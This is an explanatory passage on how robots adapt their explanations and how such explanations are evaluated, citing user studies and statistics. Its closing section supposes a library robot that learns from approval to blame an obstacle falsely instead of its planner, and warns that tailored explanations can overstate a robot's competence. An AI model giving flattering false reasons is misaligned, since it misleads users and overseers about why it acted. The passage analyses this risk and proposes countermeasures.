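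A delay of a few seconds matters more to someone following a robot guide dog than to a nurse reading an answer on a phone. A robot walking at half a metre per second covers two metres in four seconds, so a chair it describes as "on the left" may already be behind it. *Gaze-supported Large Language Model Framework for Bi-directional Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) compared a robot driven by an LLM with a scripted one. Participants described the LLM's responses as clear, but some criticised long delays, and one wondered whether the wait was their own fault. The LLM version also used about 11 per cent more energy than the scripted one.

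Choosing the content first gives the library robot one way to hide the delay. As soon as it has decided what to explain, it can say "There's a chair in my way" from a template and prepare the adapted part while it speaks.

Errors can also pass from one stage to the next. Suppose that the first stage chooses the right reasons 95 per cent of the time, and that the second independently spoils 5 per cent of the explanations. The final explanation is then right in

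0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90,

or 90 per cent of cases. If a check catches four out of five spoiled texts and the robot uses the unadapted version instead, this rises to

0.95 × (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8) = 0.94.

A single call that is right 92 per cent of the time would therefore be more accurate than the sequence without the check, but less accurate than the sequence with it. Improving the check would not raise the sequence's accuracy above 95 per cent, because the check compares the rewritten text with the chosen reasons, which may already be wrong. The designer has to compare the reasons with the log to find such errors.

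### Whether stronger models make the second stage unnecessary

The case for two stages would be weaker if a strong model could choose the right facts and word them without distortion in a single call. The 2026 systems give only indirect evidence on whether one can, because none of their evaluations compared the two designs using the same strong model and the same facts about a robot.

HEXAR's specialised explainers were more accurate than a single LLM given all the logs. However, Love and colleagues used phi4, which is small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, so a stronger model might close much of the gap. The single LLM was already competitive on navigation and planning, where the specialised explainers were also LLMs, but it was much less accurate where the specialised explainer was a causal model. These results support using a better source of reasons, which is separate from adapting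 the explanation afterwards.

Stronger models can also fail to find the reasons. *LabRobFail* (2026) tests whether models can analyse robot failures in chemistry laboratories. In 52 per cent of cases, GPT-5.4 correctly judged whether something had failed. It identified when the failure happened in 16 per cent and the type of failure in 39 per cent. OpenAI has released considerably stronger models since, which may do better. But if the first stage explains the wrong failure, the second stage cannot correct the explanation by adapting it.

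The evidence on wording is more favourable to strong models. In He and Martens's experiments, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could usually correct a text when told only the type of error, while weaker models needed to be told what to change. If newer models rarely add or lose a fact, a second call that only rewrites the text will help little.

The designer needs a record of the intended facts, however good the model is. A single LLM call can provide one if the LLM lists the facts it will use before it writes the sentence. A program can then compare the list with the log and the sentence with the list. This is faster than two calls, but the check is still necessary because the LLM may write a sentence that does not match the list.

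The single call would also have to use the listener's memory without first using a full explanation to search it. GPT-4o mini could not do this. When it received the whole memory in a single call, it shortened explanations of new topics by 65 per cent after a week, almost exactly as much as explanations of known ones. Repeating that test with a current model would show whether it can ignore irrelevant memories, or whether the robot still has to fix the content before it looks up what the listener knows.

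## How to tell whether an adapted explanation is better

A robot that remembers what people have heard can shorten its explanations, but a shorter explanation is better only if the listener still learns enough from it. Researchers judge explanations by at least five standards:

- **Faithfulness:** the reason the robot gives really caused its behaviour.
- **Measured understanding:** listeners can say why the robot acted, or predict what it would do in a new situation.
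- **Task performance:** people finish a task faster or make fewer mistakes.
- **Satisfaction:** listeners like the explanation or find it useful.
- **Calibrated trust:** people rely on the robot when it is right and not when it is wrong.

The same explanation can do well by one standard and badly by another. If the library robot says only "Please move the chair", the reader may clear the aisle at once without learning why the robot didn't push the chair itself. A polite falsehood may satisfy the reader without getting the chair moved.

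Trust is the easiest standard to misread, because more of it is not always better. Suppose a robot's advice is right 70 per cent of the time, and two groups of people hear different explanations of it:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts right advice | 95% | 85% |
| Accepts wrong advice | 60% | 15% |
| Follows the robot overall | 84.5% | 64% |
| Decides correctly | 78.5% | 85% |

Group A follows the robot more often and would probably report more trust in it, but group B makes better decisions. A researcher who recorded only trust ratings would choose the wrong explanation.

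### What each measure tests

Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues, in *A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction*, divide the available measures into four groups: the quality of an explanation's content, its effects, its faithfulness, and its timing and the need for it. The working definition of content and delivery sorts the same measures differently:

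| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Checking whether the robot acts the same way whenever the same explanation applies | Content |
| Counting the rules or factors that an explanation mentions | Content |
| Asking whether an explanation was necessary | Content |
| Asking whether it came at the right moment | Delivery |
| Comparing it with explanations that people wrote | Both |
| Asking listeners to predict the robot's behaviour | Both |
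| Measuring time, errors or completed tasks | Both |
| Rating satisfaction, trust or liking | Both |

Almost every measure that involves a listener tests both the content of an explanation and its delivery, so a low score or a complaint does not show which one to fix.

A designer can check for consistent behaviour and count reasons without a listener, but these methods also have limits. If the robot says it stopped because a chair blocked the aisle, the designer can check whether it stops at every chair that blocks an aisle. Counting reasons is quicker but gives the designer less information. Some researchers subtract points for each extra rule, yet one study in the survey found that people prefer complex explanations with several causes. Wachowiak and colleagues stress that neither listeners' opinions nor their performance can show that an explanation is faithful.

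### Liking without understanding

Several experiments have measured liking or trust alongside understanding, and the results often differ. In *What Does a Meow Mean?*, Chi, Rébola and Malle (2026) showed 315 people over 65 a robot cat that communicates through sounds, coloured lights and icons on its collar. With all three signals, people interpreted the cat correctly in 62 per cent of cases (the median of nine situations). This fell to 41 per cent without the icons and rose to 70 per cent without the sounds.

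Removing the icons made the cat seem much harder to understand (by 1.18 standard deviations) but lowered people's acceptance of it by only 0.31 standard deviations. A designer who asked only whether people liked the cat could have removed the icons, its most informative signal. The experiment is indirect evidence about explanations, because the cat conveys messages such as a reminder to take medicine, not reasons for its behaviour.

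*Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) reports a study in which 210 people predicted a robot's next action from videos. Their accuracy varied widely with the type of signal and was only about 14 per cent with no signal, but differences in trust were not statistically significant.

Satisfaction can also rise while reported understanding stays the same. In *Towards Personalized Explanation of Robot Path Planning via User Feedback* (2020), people were more satisfied with personalised explanations than with basic ones but said they understood both about equally well. The basic explanations gave no reasons, so the two kinds differed in more than personalisation.

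Different standards can also give the same result. *Not all users are the same* (2021) compared explanations for a particular type of user with explanations meant to suit every type, with 20 people in each group. The personalised explanations did better on every measure, including how well people remembered the robot's model of the task.

### Three kinds of explanation in a simulated car

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025) tested preference and performance together in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*. Participants directed a self-driving car through a simulated city with hidden roadblocks. At each junction, the car suggested a direction and explained why, then the participant decided where to go.

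About 30 per cent of the suggestions were wrong, and the explanation gave them away. Participants had learned that if the car mentioned something irrelevant, such as the weather or the radio, they should do the opposite of what it suggested. The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand, in three forms:

- **Language:** a sentence, for example that the car should turn left because there is construction on the right.
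- **Feature-importance map:** a picture of the road with the supposedly important areas highlighted.
- **Decision tree:** a flowchart of true-or-false checks, with the path to the suggestion highlighted.

In the first study, each of 30 people completed three journeys with each form. The paper gives no standardised effect sizes, so the ones below are rough calculations from its test statistics, on a scale from 0 to 1. Those for preference and repeated mistakes estimate how much of the variation the form accounts for. The other two show how similar the ranking of the forms was from person to person.

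| Measure | Result | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Language first, maps second, trees last (p < 0.001 for each pair) | 0.46 |
| Wrong advice accepted | Less with language than with maps (p = 0.002) | 0.20 |
| Time to decide | Longest with trees (p < 0.001) | 0.41 |
| Mistakes made back to back | Fewest with trees (p ≤ 0.001 for each pair) | 0.18 |

Explanations in language did best overall, but people were least likely to repeat a mistake after getting the form they liked least. People who preferred a particular form also did not perform best with it.

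This led Silva and colleagues to a strategy that balances the two. The car keeps one set of probabilities for choosing each form, d_P, based on whether the person wants to see it again, and another, d_T, based on the person's mistakes with it. It then combines them:

d_B = λ · d_P + (1 − λ) · d_T.

A neural network predicts where the person will turn. The weight on the person's preferences, λ, is high if the network predicts that the person will turn correctly and low if it predicts a mistake. Suppose a tree has a probability of 0.1 based on the preferences and 0.5 based on the record of mistakes. The car then shows a tree with probability 0.18 when λ is 0.8, and 0.42 when λ is 0.2.

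In the second study, 60 people each tried the balanced strategy and one alternative:

| Alternative | People | How the balanced strategy compared |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12 | People preferred it (p = 0.04) and accepted less wrong advice (p = 0.03) |
| Preferences only | 12 | People said "yes" to its explanations less often (p = 0.02), but accepted less wrong advice (p = 0.02) and took fewer unnecessary steps (p = 0.04) |
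| Performance only | 24 | No significant difference |
| Language only | 12 | No significant difference |

The conflict between standards is clearest in the comparison with "preferences only". The published statistics imply that eight of the nine people whose ratings differed said "yes" more often to the strategy that followed their preferences. They also imply that six people accepted different amounts of wrong advice under the two strategies, and all of them accepted more when the car followed their preferences.

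The evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest. The p-values for wrong advice and extra steps are consistent only with one-sided tests, which look for a difference in the expected direction. With two-sided tests, only the p-value for the reduction in wrong advice compared with "preferences only" would stay below 0.05. The study also doesn't show that the balanced strategy is better than considering performance alone. Silva and colleagues conclude that the balanced strategy is no worse than always using language, but 12 people are too few to establish that.

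Accepting wrong advice did not always mean that a participant had misunderstood the explanation. Some recognised that the explanation was faulty but followed the suggestion anyway, because it pointed towards their destination and they hoped it would be right this time.

The study does not show whether content or medium made the difference. The sentence gave one reason, the tree showed a chain of conditions, and the map marked places without showing why they mattered. People may have repeated fewer mistakes with trees because trees are a good medium or because they contained more of the car's supposed reasoning. Giving another group the tree's conditions as sentences would help separate the two effects.

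### Two rescue simulations and their samples

Two student theses from Delft University of Technology tested adaptive explanations in simulated rescue work. In *The Influence of Adapting an Agent's Explanation Style*, Kap (2022) had 46 people lead a rescue robot through a disaster site with 21 survivors. For half of them, the robot picked one of five explanation styles at random. For the others, it alternated between the two styles ranked highest for the situation in an earlier survey. The styles included naming the most important factor and giving the robot's confidence.

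| | Random styles | Highest-ranked styles | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors saved | 34.4% | 36.2% | 0.43 |
| Awareness of the situation (up to 100) | 82.1 | 83.9 | 0.46 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.84 | 5.32 | 0.016 |
| How understandable the robot seemed (1 to 7) | 5.33 | 5.99 | 0.006 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 5.07 | 5.87 | 0.046 |
| Times people followed its advice | 6.2 | 4.7 | 0.038 |

The differences in trust and apparent understandability were large, at 0.74 and 0.87 standard deviations, but people did not do significantly better at the task or at questions about the situation. They reported more trust in the robot but followed its advice less often. Kap did not record how much advice each person received, so nobody can tell whether the extra trust was justified.

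The robot was also adaptive only in a weak sense, because it learned nothing about the person it was working with. It may have done better simply because it avoided unpopular styles or was more consistent. The styles differed in content too, since they gave different kinds of facts.

Ibanez (2024), in *How do adaptive explanations that become more abstract over time*, tested a firefighting robot with 40 people. For half of them, the robot's explanations became shorter and less detailed each time a situation recurred, while for the others they stayed the same. The two groups did not differ significantly in trust in the robot's ability (p = 0.68), trust in its morals (p = 0.75), satisfaction (p = 0.73) or how often they overruled it (p = 0.25). The study didn't test whether people still understood the robot's reasons once the details were gone.

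With 20 people per group, an experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.5, which many designers would care about, it needs about 64 people per group, and for a difference of 0.3 it needs about 175. The result from Ibanez therefore makes a very large effect unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one. For satisfaction, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.47 points worse to 0.34 points better on a five-point scale.

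A non-significant result can still be useful if its confidence interval is narrow in practical terms. In Kap's experiment, the interval runs from about 2.5 percentage points fewer survivors with the preferred styles to 6 points more. The preferred styles therefore probably saved no more than one or two extra people out of 21 on average, at least on this map.

Small samples also exaggerate the effects they detect. With 23 people per group, a difference has to reach about 0.6 standard deviations to be significant, so the large differences in trust and understandability may shrink in a bigger study. Testing many ratings makes false positives more likely. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, people rated the robot guide dog more dependable with one kind of explanation than with another (p = 0.047), but after a correction for multiple comparisons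 the p-value was 0.134. Wachowiak and colleagues recommend such corrections, as well as calculating the sample size needed and registering the hypotheses in advance.

### An experiment that would separate the effects

To find out whether content or delivery matters, researchers have to cross them, which means testing every combination. In the library, four groups of visitors could receive these explanations:

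| | Spoken | On a screen |
|---|---|---|
| The chair only | "A chair is in my way." | The same words |
| The chair and the rule | "A chair is in my way, and I may not push furniture." | The same words |

Afterwards, everyone would say why the robot had stopped and predict whether it would push a light box out of its way. Differences between the rows would show the effect of content, and differences between the columns would show the effect of delivery.

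The design would also show whether the effect of the content depends on the medium. Suppose 40 per cent of visitors predict correctly when they learn only about the chair, whether they hear or read the explanation. If they also learn the rule, 60 per cent predict correctly after hearing the explanation and 80 per cent after reading it. Adding the rule then helps by 20 percentage points in speech and 40 in text, so a designer would need to consider the medium when choosing the content.

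Testing whether adaptation helps requires two more groups. In the first, the robot adapts its explanations to each person. In the second, each person receives an exact copy of the explanations given to someone in the first group. SNAPE-PM's experiment lacked this second group as a control. If both groups understand the robot equally well, matching the explanations to the person made no detectable difference, and any advantage over the four fixed versions came from something else, such as extra time.

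Such an experiment, with four equal groups, would need about 128 participants to detect a difference of half a standard deviation between the two contents or between the two media. It would need about 500 to detect a difference of that size between the effect of content in one medium and its effect in the other.

No published robot experiment seems to have combined all these parts. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Its 25 participants steered a robot arm with a joystick while the robot guessed which object they wanted and helped them reach it. The robot gave its guess on a screen or through headphones, and either named only the most likely object or included alternatives with its confidence in each. The robot's control program stayed the same throughout.

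Communicating the guess helped the person and the robot agree on a goal and reduced corrections, but giving fuller information did not consistently improve on this. People's preferences depended on the task. When they put groceries on shelves, 52 per cent preferred the detailed picture and 24 per cent the simple one. When they sorted recycling on a more cluttered table, the figures were 16 and 48 per cent respectively.

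Even here, the content differed slightly between the two media. The detailed picture marked every possible object, while the detailed speech included only those the robot considered more than 40 per cent likely, so at most two. The robot also conveyed what it thought the person wanted, not why it acted. Nobody received feedback adapted to someone else.

Taschdjian (2020), in *Why Did the Robot Cross the Road?*, presented three types of explanation as text, icons and charts. A robot had folded a shirt inside out, and 120 people chose the best explanation of the mistake. Each person saw one type of explanation in all three media, and about half chose text. The study measured which explanation people preferred, not how well they understood it. Taschdjian also doubts that words, icons and charts can ever match exactly in content. Ngo's experiment with speech, arm movements and projections had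 the same matching problem. Comparing speech with written text, as in the library example, largely avoids this mismatch.

### Rewarding a robot for approval

Measures matter even more when a robot learns from them. Suppose that 60 per cent of visitors approve when the library robot truthfully says that its route planner ran out of time, and 80 per cent approve when it falsely blames an obstacle. If the robot can vary its reasons and learns only from approval, it will learn to blame obstacles, even without any intention to deceive.

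The strategy based only on preferences in the experiment by Silva and colleagues is a mild example. It could only choose among three forms of explanation, not invent reasons, yet people approved of it more and accepted more wrong advice. *Let people fail!* (2024) reports that people relied more on a robot's suggestions when its explanations were adaptive rather than standard. Whether such persuasiveness helps or harms people depends on whether the suggestions are good.

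Doğan, Markelius and Gunes (2026), in *Designing Social Robots with Ethical, User-Adaptive Explainability*, warn that a carefully tailored explanation can make a robot seem more competent than it is, especially if a large language model writes it. Their paper is an argument without an experiment, and it makes four recommendations:

1. Fit the medium and complexity of explanations to the person, the task and the culture.
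2. Design explanations together with the people who will receive them.
3. Adapt first to broad groups and then more finely, as far as the available data and technology allow.
4. Prefer small, carefully chosen datasets that represent minorities fairly to ever larger ones.

These recommendations mainly concern access and fairness, and would not stop a robot from learning to please its users. Designing with users could make the problem worse if designers assume that what people ask for is what helps them. Doğan and colleagues address over-trust more directly when they recommend that robots give only reasons the system can reliably justify, signal uncertainty and the limits of their competence, and sometimes explain briefly or only on request.

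To address this worry, researchers could reward the robot when visitors understand its behavior, rather than when they approve of its explanation. After an explanation, they could ask a visitor to predict whether the robot would drive on if somebody moved the chair. A flattering falsehood would then earn no reward, as long as the researchers score the prediction against what the robot actually does. If they instead score whether the visitor remembers the stated reason, a visitor who believes a false explanation will get full marks.

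Comprehension tests also have weaknesses. If people are always asked the same question, a robot can learn to give them the answer without explaining anything else, so the questions have to vary. Few library visitors will take a test, but a robot can learn from volunteers before it starts work and from what visitors do afterwards. Someone moving the chair is weaker evidence of understanding, because a plain request could also get them to move it.

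Ratings are still useful for questions only the listener can answer, such as whether a voice is irritating or a screen is hard to read. A designer can let the robot learn from these ratings once its reasons are fixed and checked against the log, so that the ratings change only how it delivers them. But a more confident voice may persuade people to follow bad advice, so the designer should keep counting how often they do.
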